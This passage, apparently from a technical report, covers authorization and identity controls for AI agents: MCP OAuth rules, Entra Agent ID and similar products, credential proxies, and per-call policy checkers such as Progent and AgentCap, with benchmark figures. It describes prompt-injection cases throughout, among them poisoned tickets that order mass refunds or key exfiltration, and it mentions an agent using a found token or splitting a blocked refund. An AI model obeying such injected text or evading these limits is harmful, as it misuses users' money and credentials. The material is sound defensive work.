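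The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons why MCP servers should not forward tokens unchecked. The provider's logs may show the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Clients that can use their tokens directly with the provider can bypass the MCP server's limits, such as a cap on requests. And someone with a stolen token can use such a server as a relay for extracting data.

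Even with the ban, MCP does not require the second token to identify Alice or her agent. A server can comply by obtaining a token only in its own name, but this recreates the shared service account, and the provider cannot tell Alice's refunds from Bob's. The server then has to check each person's rights itself before it calls the provider.

Servers of this kind can also become confused deputies during login. Suppose an MCP server uses one fixed identifier at the payment provider for all its clients. Alice approves access once, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser so she won't have to approve it again. An attacker registers his own client with the MCP server and sends Alice a link that starts a new login. When she clicks it, the provider finds the cookie and skips the approval page. The MCP server then sends its one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access in Alice's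 name. MCP therefore requires such servers to ask for Alice's consent separately for each client before sending her to the provider.

#### What changed from earlier revisions

The ban on passthrough predates the July revision, since Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), from the June 2025 revision, already describes the practice as forbidden. WorkOS (2026) says the requirement to name the intended server dates from the same revision. It adds that developers still widely omit both this step and the server's audience check. An agent that uses MCP may therefore lack protections that have been required for more than a year.

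The newest protection is against the *mix-up attack*. An agent's software may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them tries to make the client send him a code that an honest server issued. PKCE does not help, because the client sends its secret along with the code. Under the July rules, the client records which server it is sending Alice to. If the response names its issuer, the client must check that name against its record before redeeming the code. For now, the rules only recommend that servers include the name, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves it out.

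The list of changes for the Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires clients to store the credentials from each authorization server separately and never use them with another server. It retires the older registration method, in which a client sent its details to the authorization server and received an identifier. Clients should now publish a description of themselves at a web address they control and use that address as their identifier, which MCP first recommended in November 2025. An impostor running on Alice's computer can still present a genuine client's address, so the approval page has to show where the authorization code will be sent.

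#### What the rules leave out

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and communicates with the client through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment instead. So the rules would not have protected a powerful token on a developer's laptop, like the one at PocketOS.

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) acknowledges that the protocol's rules assume a person is approving access in a browser, but a growing number of calls come from agents whose user is absent or that pass work to other agents. Dantuluri and Sundi find no support in the July revision for narrowing authority at each handoff or for recording the chain of agents. The maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) plan to work on both through Token Exchange and related standards. They aim for a release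 on 30 March 2027, but call the plan their current thinking and make no firm commitment.

### What the other standards add

An actor claim is only as reliable as the check the authorization server made before writing it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) provides that check for software a company runs itself. A trusted service checks details of a running program, such as which machine it is on and which account started it, and issues it a short-lived cryptographic identity that renews automatically. The invoice agent can then prove which program it is without keeping a password in a file. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF effort to let programs in different systems and clouds recognise such identities.

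DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) makes stolen tokens harder to use. The agent's software keeps a private key, the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key, and each request includes a fresh signature made with the private key. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature. DPoP would help less on a machine like the PocketOS developer's, where an agent that finds the token may also be able to use the key. Dantuluri and Sundi tested a related design, which ties tokens to a program's identity, and found that a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present that identity. DPoP's signature covers the request's address and method but not its contents, so it does not control whether the refund is for $40 or $4,000.

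Rich Authorization Requests can hold such details. Ordinary scopes are short labels, such as `refunds:write`, with no place for an amount. With this standard, the client can ask for permission to refund at most $40 against one invoice, and the authorization server can put that permission in the token. This expresses the task's set in the intersection rule almost exactly. However, the standard supplies only a general structure, so the billing company has to decide which fields describe a refund, and its API has to enforce them.

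The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) is for companies whose employees use many applications. It spares Alice a separate approval page for each one. The agent's software sends proof of Alice's login to the company's identity provider, the central login system that the applications already trust. The provider checks company policy and returns a signed grant for one application. The agent's software then exchanges the grant for an access token at that application's authorization server. MCP offers this through an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The company's administrators, rather than Alice, decide which applications her agent can reach. They can apply one policy to everyone, but Alice may never see which applications those are.

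Behind an API, a refund may pass through several internal services before any money moves, and often only the first sees Alice's token. A Transaction Token is a short-lived record that the company creates when a request enters its systems. It identifies the person who started the request and includes details such as the invoice and amount. The token travels with the request, so the service that sends the money can compare the payment with what the first service approved.

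NIST describes WIMSE and ID-JAG as emerging, and Transaction Tokens as work still under way. A company that builds on drafts may have to change its software if the final text differs. MCP refers to a draft, OAuth 2.1, which combines OAuth 2.0 and its later security advice in one document.

| Specification | Problem it addresses | Status | Place in MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access without a password | IETF standard | Basis of the core rules, through the OAuth 2.1 draft |
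| Token Exchange | Handing work to another agent | IETF standard, RFC 8693 | Planned |
| SPIFFE | Identifying running software | Open specification outside the IETF | Not in the core rules; related work planned |
| WIMSE | Identifying software across systems | IETF drafts | Maintainers are coordinating with the IETF group |
| DPoP | Stolen tokens | IETF standard, RFC 9449 | Planned |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permissions with details such as an amount | IETF standard, RFC 9396 | Not in the core rules |
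| ID-JAG | Access across a company's applications | IETF draft | Optional extension |
| Transaction Tokens | Context along a chain of internal calls | IETF draft | Not in the core rules |

### Three hops and two organisations

Suppose the invoice agent now has to arrange Alice's refund as well as find the double charge. In the first hop, the support agent hands the job to the invoice agent. The invoice agent then contacts a refund agent at the payment provider, a separate company, and the refund agent calls the provider's payment ledger.

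The company can secure the first hop with existing tools because both agents use its authorization server, which can identify them, narrow the token and record the chain. Few developers get this without extra work. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular kits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits by default what a second agent can do. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of the other two.

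They then built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised second agent with a forwarded bearer token could carry out all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could carry out an average of 1.5. The gap is wide because the simulation gave the bearer token access to everything and the second agent a tiny task. The more useful results are that the broker enforced its limits under 11 direct attacks and that each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, too little to justify leaving it out. The simulation doesn't show whether a company could define its real tasks as narrowly. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker.

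The request leaves the company at the second hop. The payment provider has a contract with Alice's company but does not know Alice or the invoice agent. The company's authorization server can sign a statement that names Alice and both agents, and the provider's server can issue its own token based on that statement. The provider can verify the company's signature, but not that Alice asked for a refund or that the company compared the three sets correctly. The only set the provider knows independently is what the company may do as its customer.

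So the details of the refund are more useful to the provider than the names. If the request specifies a $40 refund on a particular charge, the provider can check that the charge exists and that nobody has refunded it yet. This protects against many errors made earlier in the chain, whoever made them.

Accountability is harder to preserve across services. The OpenID Foundation describes a chain of four hops in which the last service can identify the caller only as "Agent D", and argues that existing token formats do not represent such a chain cleanly. But Dantuluri and Sundi rate Token Exchange as sufficient for tracing authority. A nested actor claim can hold all the names, but a service can rely on them only if it trusts the server that wrote them, and a company may not want to give its suppliers the names of its employees. A workable compromise is a shared reference number for the request.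 The provider logs the number and the company keeps the record that connects it to Alice, so an investigator needs both records to trace the request to her.

The provider also has to know which authorization servers to trust. The OpenID Foundation reports that companies commonly keep lists of partners and register their keys by hand, which becomes unmanageable as partners multiply. It recommends trusted authorities that publish signed descriptions of each organisation and its keys, citing its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example. If a check fails, the provider should refuse the request and not fall back on old keys. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker would not solve this problem as it stands. It signs tokens with its own secret and has to check every call itself, and the provider is unlikely to route its calls through a customer's program.

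Alice's company has no control over the third hop. The provider decides what its refund agent may do in the ledger, and it could give that agent far more access than one refund needs. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to at least limit the scope and lifetime of what they delegate to agents they don't control. These limits restrict what the refund agent can do in the company's name if it goes wrong.

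### Revoking access during a task

If Alice's manager notices odd refunds while the agents are still working, suspending the support agent may not stop them at once. A service can check a JWT's signature and expiry without contacting the authorization server. This check is fast, but it doesn't detect the suspension, so the service will accept a five-minute token until it expires.

Handovers can lengthen that delay. If the support agent's token runs from 10:00 to 10:05 and the invoice agent exchanges it for a new one at 10:04, the new token may last until 10:09. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the first token does not cancel the second unless the company adds that feature. The simplest precaution is never to let a new token outlast the one it came from. The authorization server should also refuse further exchanges and cancel any refresh token as soon as someone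 revokes the original grant. The Coalition also recommends invalidating every token down the chain, through a central service or by notifying each system.

To stop an agent immediately, the billing API can check with the authorization server on every call that the token is still valid. This slows each call and makes billing depend on that server being available. It is reasonable to check before every refund and rely on short token expiry for reading invoices. Even this is not enough when another company issues the token. If the provider has issued its refund agent a one-hour token, Alice's company can only ask the provider to cancel it, so the two companies should agree beforehand how such requests work and how quickly the provider will act.

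Revocation also leaves tasks half done. If the manager cuts off the agents after the refund has reached the provider but before anyone has closed the ticket, whoever takes over may pay the refund again, as could happen after a database restore. The request numbers in MCP's July revision do not help catch such repeats, because the client must resend a request under a new number even when the connection breaks before the answer arrives. The refund tool therefore has to build its own identifier from the charge, not the session, so that the identifier stays the same whether the original agent, its replacement or Alice tries again.

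## Microsoft Entra Agent ID and other commercial identity systems

A token can name Alice's agent only if some system has a record of that agent. Companies keep such records for employees in a directory. When someone leaves, an administrator closes the account, and that person can no longer sign in to any application that relies on the directory. Directory vendors now offer the same service for agents.

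Microsoft's identity system for AI agents is Entra Agent ID, part of Entra, which companies use for employee logins. Microsoft first showed a preview in May 2025, according to ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features*. Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, dates the full release to April 2026.

### Registering the agent and naming a sponsor

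Suppose Alice's company wants to register its support agent. A developer first creates a *blueprint*, a template for agents of one kind. Microsoft allows a blueprint only to create and remove agent identities. The service that hosts the agent logs in as the blueprint and requests a new identity from Entra. If the company runs one support agent for Europe and another for America, it can create both from the same blueprint and give each its own identity and permissions.

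Some of Microsoft's tools do this automatically, though not always from the start. In Foundry, its service for building agents, all agents in a project share one identity until a developer publishes them, as Microsoft explains. Unpublished agents therefore have the same weakness as a shared service account.

Each agent identity needs at least one *sponsor*, the person or group accountable for why the agent exists and whether it should keep its access. A separate, optional *owner* manages the agent's settings and credentials. For example, Alice's manager could sponsor the support agent without being able to change its login settings, while a developer owns it. If an employee creates an agent and names no sponsor, that employee becomes the sponsor. A group sponsor helps cover holidays and staff turnover, but it weakens the accountability of any one named person, because each member can assume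 that another is monitoring the agent.

When a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes to that person's manager. The agent still has a sponsor on record, but the manager may never have heard of the agent, so the handover is useful only if the manager finds out what it does.

Sponsors can switch an agent off. Microsoft's page on these roles is inconsistent about whether they can switch it on again, but *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, from the documentation-tracking site Entra Diff, reports a later correction that says they cannot. An owner or administrator has to do it. This is a good division of labour because Alice's manager can stop a run of strange refunds at once, and someone technical has a chance to find the cause before the agent starts again.

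### Credentials and permissions

The support agent has no password or key of its own. Microsoft keeps the credential on the blueprint, which obtains tokens for the agents made from it. According to the security company Semperis, a blueprint accepts a client secret (a string much like an API key), a certificate, or a federated credential. With a federated credential, the platform where the software runs confirms the software's identity, so there is no long-lived secret to store. This is the safest choice, because a thief who obtained a blueprint's secret could request tokens for every agent made from it.

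When the agent works for Alice, Entra uses a procedure similar to Token Exchange. Alice's login produces a token meant for the blueprint. The blueprint uses its own credential to obtain a second token, tied to both the blueprint and the support agent. The agent's software presents both tokens to Entra and receives a new one for the billing API, with Alice as its subject.

The agent can't open an approval page in Alice's browser during this procedure. According to Entra Diff, any attempt produces an error, and someone must authorise the permissions beforehand. MCP's step-up procedure therefore doesn't work on its own for an Entra agent identity. As of June 2026, Entra's usual way of forwarding a permission request to an administrator didn't work correctly for agents either, and Microsoft told users to contact the administrator themselves. As a result, administrators probably grant more permissions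 than most tickets need, to avoid being asked again.

Administrators can grant permissions in two places. The first is the blueprint. Every agent made from a blueprint can inherit the permissions an administrator approves on it, so it should carry only those that all the agents need, such as permission to read tickets. The second is an *access package*, a bundle of group memberships, API permissions and directory roles with an approval rule and an end date. The agent's software or its sponsor can request a package, or an administrator can assign one directly. Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the end date approaches, and the sponsor can request an extension, but the access ends if the sponsor does nothing.

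That default is the best part of the design, because access ends if nobody acts, when it would usually continue. But the default works over weeks or months, and Alice's ticket takes minutes. An access package also can't limit the agent to this customer or this $40, so the billing system or a policy check still has to enforce those limits.

Entra can also control access only to services that accept its tokens. Agent identities can't sign in at Entra's login pages, so they can't use single sign-on to enter a web application as Alice does. If the billing system offers only a login page or its own API keys, the company must again rely on borrowed passwords or stored keys, and deleting the agent from Entra won't cancel them. Agent ID wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from using the token it found, because Railway issued that token and alone decided whether to accept it.

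### Conditional Access

Entra can refuse a token even to an agent with the right permissions. When an agent requests a token, Entra applies rules that Microsoft calls *Conditional Access*, which consider circumstances such as whether Entra has rated the agent as high-risk or which service it is trying to access.

The rule that applies depends on the token's subject. If the support agent sorts the ticket queue overnight under its own identity, the agent is the subject, and a rule aimed at agents covers it. If it issues a refund on Alice's behalf, she is the subject, and Microsoft states that the policies target users and groups, not agent identities.

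Suppose the company blocks all high-risk agents, and Entra rates the support agent as high-risk after it reads a poisoned ticket. The overnight sorting stops, but the rule doesn't apply to the refunds the agent issues in Alice's name, which are the more dangerous part of its work. Microsoft offers a separate policy template for agents acting for users, and a company needs both. In an emergency, disabling the agent's identity is simpler. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes the templates as ways to block new tokens or stop users from signing in to agents, so the administrator still has to account for any token the agent already holds.

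In a third arrangement, Entra can give an agent its own user account if it needs a mailbox or a place in a chat system. According to Entra Diff, a policy assigned to "all users" doesn't cover these accounts, so the administrator has to select agents explicitly.

Conditional Access for agents also costs extra, because it requires a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) shows that Microsoft changed its documentation in August 2026 to list the licence as a current requirement instead of an upcoming one. A company may therefore have agent identities without the rules that make them useful in defending against an attack.

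### Review and removal

Agents are easy to forget because nobody notices when they become inactive. Microsoft is testing a policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Administrators have to turn this policy on. They can also write policies that require a sponsor to confirm periodically that an agent is still needed. Inactivity is a good sign that a company has abandoned an agent, but checking for it won't catch active agents that have been hijacked or that do useful work with far more access than they need. A person has to review what those agents can access.

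The reviewer may have trouble finding out what an agent has done, because as of June 2026 Entra's audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities. According to Microsoft, an agent acting under its own identity appears as a *service principal*, the entry used for ordinary applications, and an agent's user account appears as a user. The reviewer has to look up the identifier to learn that it belongs to an agent, and someone reading the log quickly could mistake the agent for a person.

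Disabling an agent's identity stops only that agent, while disabling its blueprint stops every agent made from it, which is useful if someone steals the blueprint's credential. A software company that sells its agent to other firms has to be more careful, because disabling the blueprint everywhere can also break the agent for its customers.

An administrator can usually restore a deleted Entra identity for 30 days, but someone with enough rights can erase it permanently before then. The company then has to create a new identity, with a new identifier, and reconnect whatever depended on the old one. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* (2026) describes a new option that blocks permanent erasure for the first seven days. The company has to select the identities in advance, up to 20 at a time, and cannot withdraw the protection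 later. Like Railway's waiting period for volumes, the option doesn't prevent the outage that follows the initial deletion.

After a company deletes an agent, the agent's user account can no longer log in but stays in the directory until someone deletes it by hand. The company also has to revoke any keys the agent held for outside services.

Several of these features are still in *preview*, meaning customers can use them before Microsoft considers them finished. Microsoft's summary of the full release lists access packages and Conditional Access without a preview label.

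| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent identities and blueprints | Generally available since April 2026 |
| Creating an identity through a guided form | Preview at the time of the full release |
| Inactivity and periodic confirmation policies | Preview |
| Automatic Entra identities for agents on outside platforms | Preview in November 2026 |
| Seven-day protection against permanent deletion | Preview in December 2026 |

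### Amazon, Okta and Google

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells AgentCore Identity as part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. It too gives each agent its own identity, listed in a central directory. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* says this identity stays the same whether the agent uses an AWS role, an OAuth token or another company's API key.

The two products differ most in where they keep credentials for outside services. AgentCore has a *token vault*, an encrypted store for tokens and keys. When Alice approves access to the billing system, the vault stores the resulting token, and AWS says only the same agent acting for the same user can retrieve it. If Bob then asks that agent for a refund, the agent can't use Alice's token. This restriction directly addresses the problem with shared service accounts.

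The protection depends on the vault receiving the right user's identifier. heeki's *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity* describes a setup in which the agent receives no token from the user. Instead, the program that calls the agent puts the user's identifier in the request, and AWS restricts this to callers that the company trusts. If a bug made that program send Alice's identifier while Bob was using it, the vault could not detect the error. A company that uses this method should test the calling program as carefully as it tests a login page.

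AWS says customers can use AgentCore Identity without the rest of AgentCore, its agent platform, and with the login system they already have. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, a repost of an AWS guide, applies it to an agent on ECS, Amazon's general service for running software. Microsoft likewise publishes instructions for using Entra identities with agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

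Okta, which sells login systems, doesn't depend on customers running their agents in its cloud. Okta for AI Agents registers agents in Okta's directory, assigns each a human owner and can store their secrets in Okta's vault for privileged accounts. Okta promotes Cross App Access, its name for the ID-JAG exchange, as the way to let an agent act for an employee. The exchange works only with applications that support it.

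Google based its agent identity system on SPIFFE. Each agent on Google's own hosting service receives a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that Google manages. Google ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, much as DPoP ties a token to a key. To use a user's data in another service, the agent still needs that user's permission through OAuth. For Alice's company, the choice between these products probably depends less on their security features than on its existing login system and which product its billing software accepts.

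### Credential proxies

A vault protects a secret in storage. AWS's example policies allow a named agent to fetch an API key from the vault, which puts the key in the memory of the agent's software. If the model can run code there, an injected instruction might get the model to print the key or send it elsewhere.

A *credential proxy* keeps the key away from the agent by adding it only after the request has left the agent. Microsoft offers something similar in a *sidecar*, a small service that runs beside the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, reproduced in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), the sidecar can obtain tokens and can also make the API calls itself. The token stays out of the agent's software only when the sidecar makes the calls.

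For Alice's refund, the agent would ask the proxy to refund charge 1182, and the proxy would attach the billing key. The agent would never hold the key, so it could not paste it into a reply to the customer or leave it in a log. An outsider who took over the agent could not copy the key and use it later from another computer. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token inside a proxy on another machine, the agent would not have found it when searching the developer's files.

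But the outsider doesn't need the key if he can get the proxy to use it for him. Suppose the proxy attaches the billing key to any request, and a poisoned ticket contains an instruction to refund every invoice. The agent sends the requests, the proxy adds the key to each one, and the billing system accepts them as valid. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

A poorly designed proxy can leak the key it is supposed to protect. If the agent can choose the destination, an attacker can use an injected instruction to direct the request to their own server, and the proxy will send the key there. Fixing the destination for each key prevents this. The proxy should also remove the key from any response it passes back to the agent, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

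The other remedy is to have the proxy check which program is calling and on whose behalf. Any program on the same machine may be able to reach a sidecar, so the sidecar should accept requests only from the agent's software and require proof that the work is for Alice. It can then refuse Bob's refund, or any call other than reading invoices and issuing refunds. To limit amounts, the proxy must also read the contents of each request, which makes it a policy check.

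### Agents that no directory lists

All of this assumes that the company has registered the agent. An employee can now build one inside a sales or accounting application without asking the IT department, and the application may give it access to everything the employee can see. Microsoft (2026) describes a company whose sales team builds agents in Salesforce, whose data team uses Databricks and whose developers use Amazon Bedrock. Each platform may have its own list of agents, and no administrator has a complete one.

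Microsoft's own platform had this gap, because some agents that office workers built in its Copilot Studio had no Entra agent identity. Microsoft began migrating them to agent identities automatically in September 2026, according to Entra Diff. The central list of agents has also moved, from Entra's administration pages to Agent 365. Microsoft announced that it would retire the old registry on 1 May 2026 and that customers would have to register some agents again. A company that missed the notice could have working agents that don't appear on the new list.

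Agent 365 now connects to outside platforms and copies their agents into its registry. In November 2026, Microsoft said these agents would also get Entra identities automatically, with the work due to finish in December. An Entra identity makes an agent easier to find and provides a place to record its sponsor, but it doesn't necessarily give Entra control over what the agent does. For example, a Salesforce agent that reads Salesforce records may never need a token from Entra. Microsoft also said in its announcement that capabilities vary by platform.

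A registry can't show which agents are missing from it, so Alice's company would have to look for them through the systems that agents use. It would list every key the billing system has issued and every application that employees have connected to their accounts, then ask who is responsible for each. This is tedious, but it also finds agents on platforms that Microsoft doesn't support.

### Vendors' figures and what a company can test

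Microsoft says that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May 2026 and November. The figure suggests that the inventory problem is real, but Microsoft does not say how many of those agents are active or have a sponsor who knows about them. The figure also can't show what share of companies' agents are registered.

Joy Chik, who runs Microsoft's identity business, told customers in November 2025 that few companies knew how many agents they had. The claim is plausible, but it also helps sell her product, and ITPro reports no sample behind it. Surveys by companies that sell identity software call for the same caution, starting with who answered, when, and who paid. Respondents also can't count agents they have never found, so an answer of "none" may only mean that the company hasn't looked.

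The technical documentation is better evidence than the announcements, especially where it describes a defect. Microsoft's statement that its logs mix agents with ordinary applications is probably true, because the company had no commercial reason to make it. The documentation's claims that a control works describe the design, and neither Microsoft's account nor another security vendor's explanation is an independent test.

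A company can run some tests itself before it trusts an agent with refunds. It can disable the agent in the middle of a batch and record when the billing system accepts the agent's last call. It can have Bob ask the agent to do something only Alice is allowed to do, and have the agent try to reach an unlisted server through the proxy. After deleting the agent, it should check whether the old billing key still works.

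## Progent and other systems that check each action

Even with a valid, short-lived token for refunds, Alice's agent can refund the wrong charge or send $400 when the company owes $40. Several research groups have built programs that check the details of every tool call against the task before allowing it.

### A policy for one refund

For the double charge in March, the company could have ordinary code apply this policy to every call the agent makes while it works on the ticket:

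```
allow list_invoices
    when customer == "C-207" and month == "2026-03"

allow issue_refund
    when customer == "C-207" and charge == "1182" and amount <= 40
    at most once

refuse everything else
```

The agent calls `issue_refund` to refund customer C-207 $40 on charge 1182. The code finds the rule for that tool and checks the call's values against the rule's conditions, which all hold. This is the first refund for the ticket, so the code records it and passes the call to the billing system.

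If the agent asks for $90 instead, the customer and charge still match, but 90 is more than 40. No other rule mentions refunds, so the last line applies and the code refuses the call. The billing system never receives it, and the model gets an error message with the reason.

The limit of one refund also stops the agent from sending the valid $40 call twice, which the intersection rule does not. But if the first call times out before the billing system acts, the code will refuse the second attempt too, and a person has to check whether the customer received the refund. For payments, this is better than risking a duplicate refund.

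The policy doesn't check whether the company charged the customer twice. If charge 1182 was for something he bought, the refund still meets every condition. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the code that enforces the policy also has to run where the agent can't bypass it, such as at the billing API or in a proxy that holds the only key.

### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a general system for writing and enforcing such policies. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the values in the call, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches neither. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do or return an error message.

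The conditions apply to one call at a time, and the rule language has no counter. Progent could therefore enforce the customer, charge and amount restrictions in Alice's policy, but it would have to remove the refund rule after the first payment to enforce the limit of one refund.

Developers can build Progent into an agent's code or run it as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

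Nobody could write rules by hand for every ticket, so Progent has a language model write them. Before the agent starts, this model reads the user's request and the list of tools and drafts the first policy. It has seen no outside text yet, so no customer can have influenced the draft. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need to change. It reads the result and drafts an update only if it decides that a change might be needed.

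An injected instruction in the result could influence that update, so Progent compares the draft with the current policy before applying it. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold, checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the draft allows. If so, Progent applies the draft immediately. Otherwise, the draft needs approval.

Suppose the first policy lets the agent refund any of this customer's charges. Once the agent has read the invoices, the model can narrow the rule to charge 1182 without approval. If text in the ticket causes the model to try to allow refunds to other customers, the solver detects the expansion and Progent holds the update for approval. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. This is a strong guarantee about changes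 to the policy, but the first policy may still be a poor one.

### How Progent performed

In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues test Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, messaging and office work. Attackers place instructions in the emails and other data that the agent reads. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

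In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a user who agrees to everything, so the 1.0% attack success rate doesn't depend on a careful reviewer. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced successful attacks to 2.5% even when Progent never updated it. Attacks aimed at the model that writes the updates raised the success rate only slightly.

In another configuration, a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it, and no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. The result shows what a nearly ideal reviewer could achieve, and real reviewers do much worse.

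GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models resist injected instructions better on their own, so Progent has fewer attacks left to prevent. Attacks on an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### AgentCap and the source of each value

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate permission for each approved call. The agent sends a request that names the tool, its input values and a purpose from a fixed list. If the request passes the policy, AgentCap signs a token for that one action and resource. A gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call. In the paper's sample policy for bank payments, a token lasts 30 seconds and works once. The token is close to Hardy's capability, except that the agent has to request each one.

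A single-use token doesn't limit Alice's agent to one refund, because the agent can apparently request another token. AgentCap checks seven conditions before it issues a token, and none of them involves counting earlier payments. The refund tool still needs its own way to detect a repeated refund.

One of the seven conditions concerns where a value came from. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions and certain fields in the company's records, and marks free text from outside as untrusted. The author also lists the values that matter most, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses a call if one of those values appears only in untrusted text. For example, if a customer's message asks the agent to send a refund to a bank account given in the message, this condition blocks the payment unless the account number is also in a trusted field of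 the company's records.

Checking where a value came from is a better test than asking whether a message looks suspicious, but it can't show that the agent picked the right value. The customer's invoices might list both the $40 charge and a legitimate annual fee of $400. Both amounts come from the billing system, so a refund of either could pass, and the company still needs the $40 limit.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal. After the third refusal, the score is 0.27 and AgentCap cuts off all the agent's access. Progent's standard error message, by contrast, includes the suggestion to "try other tools or arguments". This helps after an honest mistake, but an agent blocked from refunding $400 might issue several smaller refunds instead.

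The default settings look too strict for some work. The agent starts with a score of 0.8, and the sample policy requires at least that score for payments, so one refusal would bar the agent from paying anyone until it had completed about 80 normal actions.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from about 12% to zero with GPT-5.4. The researchers ran each test once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't check. Others used values or fields that the people who wrote the policy had failed to mark.

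### Confining a second agent

Progent and AgentCap mostly deal with what one agent may do. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that limits what an agent can pass to another by issuing a narrower token at each handover. If the support agent asks the invoice agent to find the double charge, the new token works only for the invoice agent, which can pass on no more access than it has. If the company cancels the support agent's token, the invoice agent's token stops working too.

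The broker checks each call without using a model. In tests, it stopped all four kinds of simulated attack and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. A second agent can reach only what its task includes, so adding systems to the company's network doesn't increase the damage the agent can do.

The broker's permissions specify only a tool and a resource, so a company would need something like Progent's rules to limit the amount of a refund. A policy check also needs reliable credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that a check can apply its rules correctly to a forged or overly broad token and still serve the wrong person.

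| System | What it limits | Test results | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tools and values, by rules that a model writes for each task | AgentDojo attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o | One model call at the start and one or two after each tool call |
| AgentCap | Single calls, by signed permissions and the source of important values | AgentDojo attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 | Less than 0.2 milliseconds for each check |
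| Delegation broker | What a second agent receives at a handover | It stopped all four simulated attacks, with no live model | About 2.6 millionths of a second per check and 5.4 per handover |

Progent is the slowest because its policies come from a language model, which typically takes from a few tenths of a second to several seconds to respond. A company could avoid most of that delay by writing fixed rules for common tasks.

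### Who writes the policy

A developer who writes the rules by hand has to know what the agent will need. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules for AgentDojo from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They followed good practice by finishing the rules before running the tests and not adjusting them afterwards. But they knew the kinds of task in advance, whereas a real support desk can't know what people will request tomorrow.

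Handwritten rules can also conflict. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, the program found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a different rule prohibited holding both. That mistake would only have blocked work, but the program also checks for more dangerous ones, such as letting an agent read sensitive data while it can send messages outside the company.

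Users could write the rules instead. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had a model approve the routine ones. A third wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act.

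The rule writers blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the people who reviewed everything and 54% for the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. The third group's results are a little less reliable because Yan recruited extra people only for that group after the initial random assignment. Still, the difference from the group that reviewed everything was large.

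Broad categories may be part of the problem. A participant who chose "never" for spending money would have blocked both the airport ride she had requested and a lounge pass she had not requested. A policy for the task could allow only one ride. Alice is more likely to get useful protection by confirming "refund charge 1182, $40" than by setting a general rule for refunds.

### Tasks nobody foresaw

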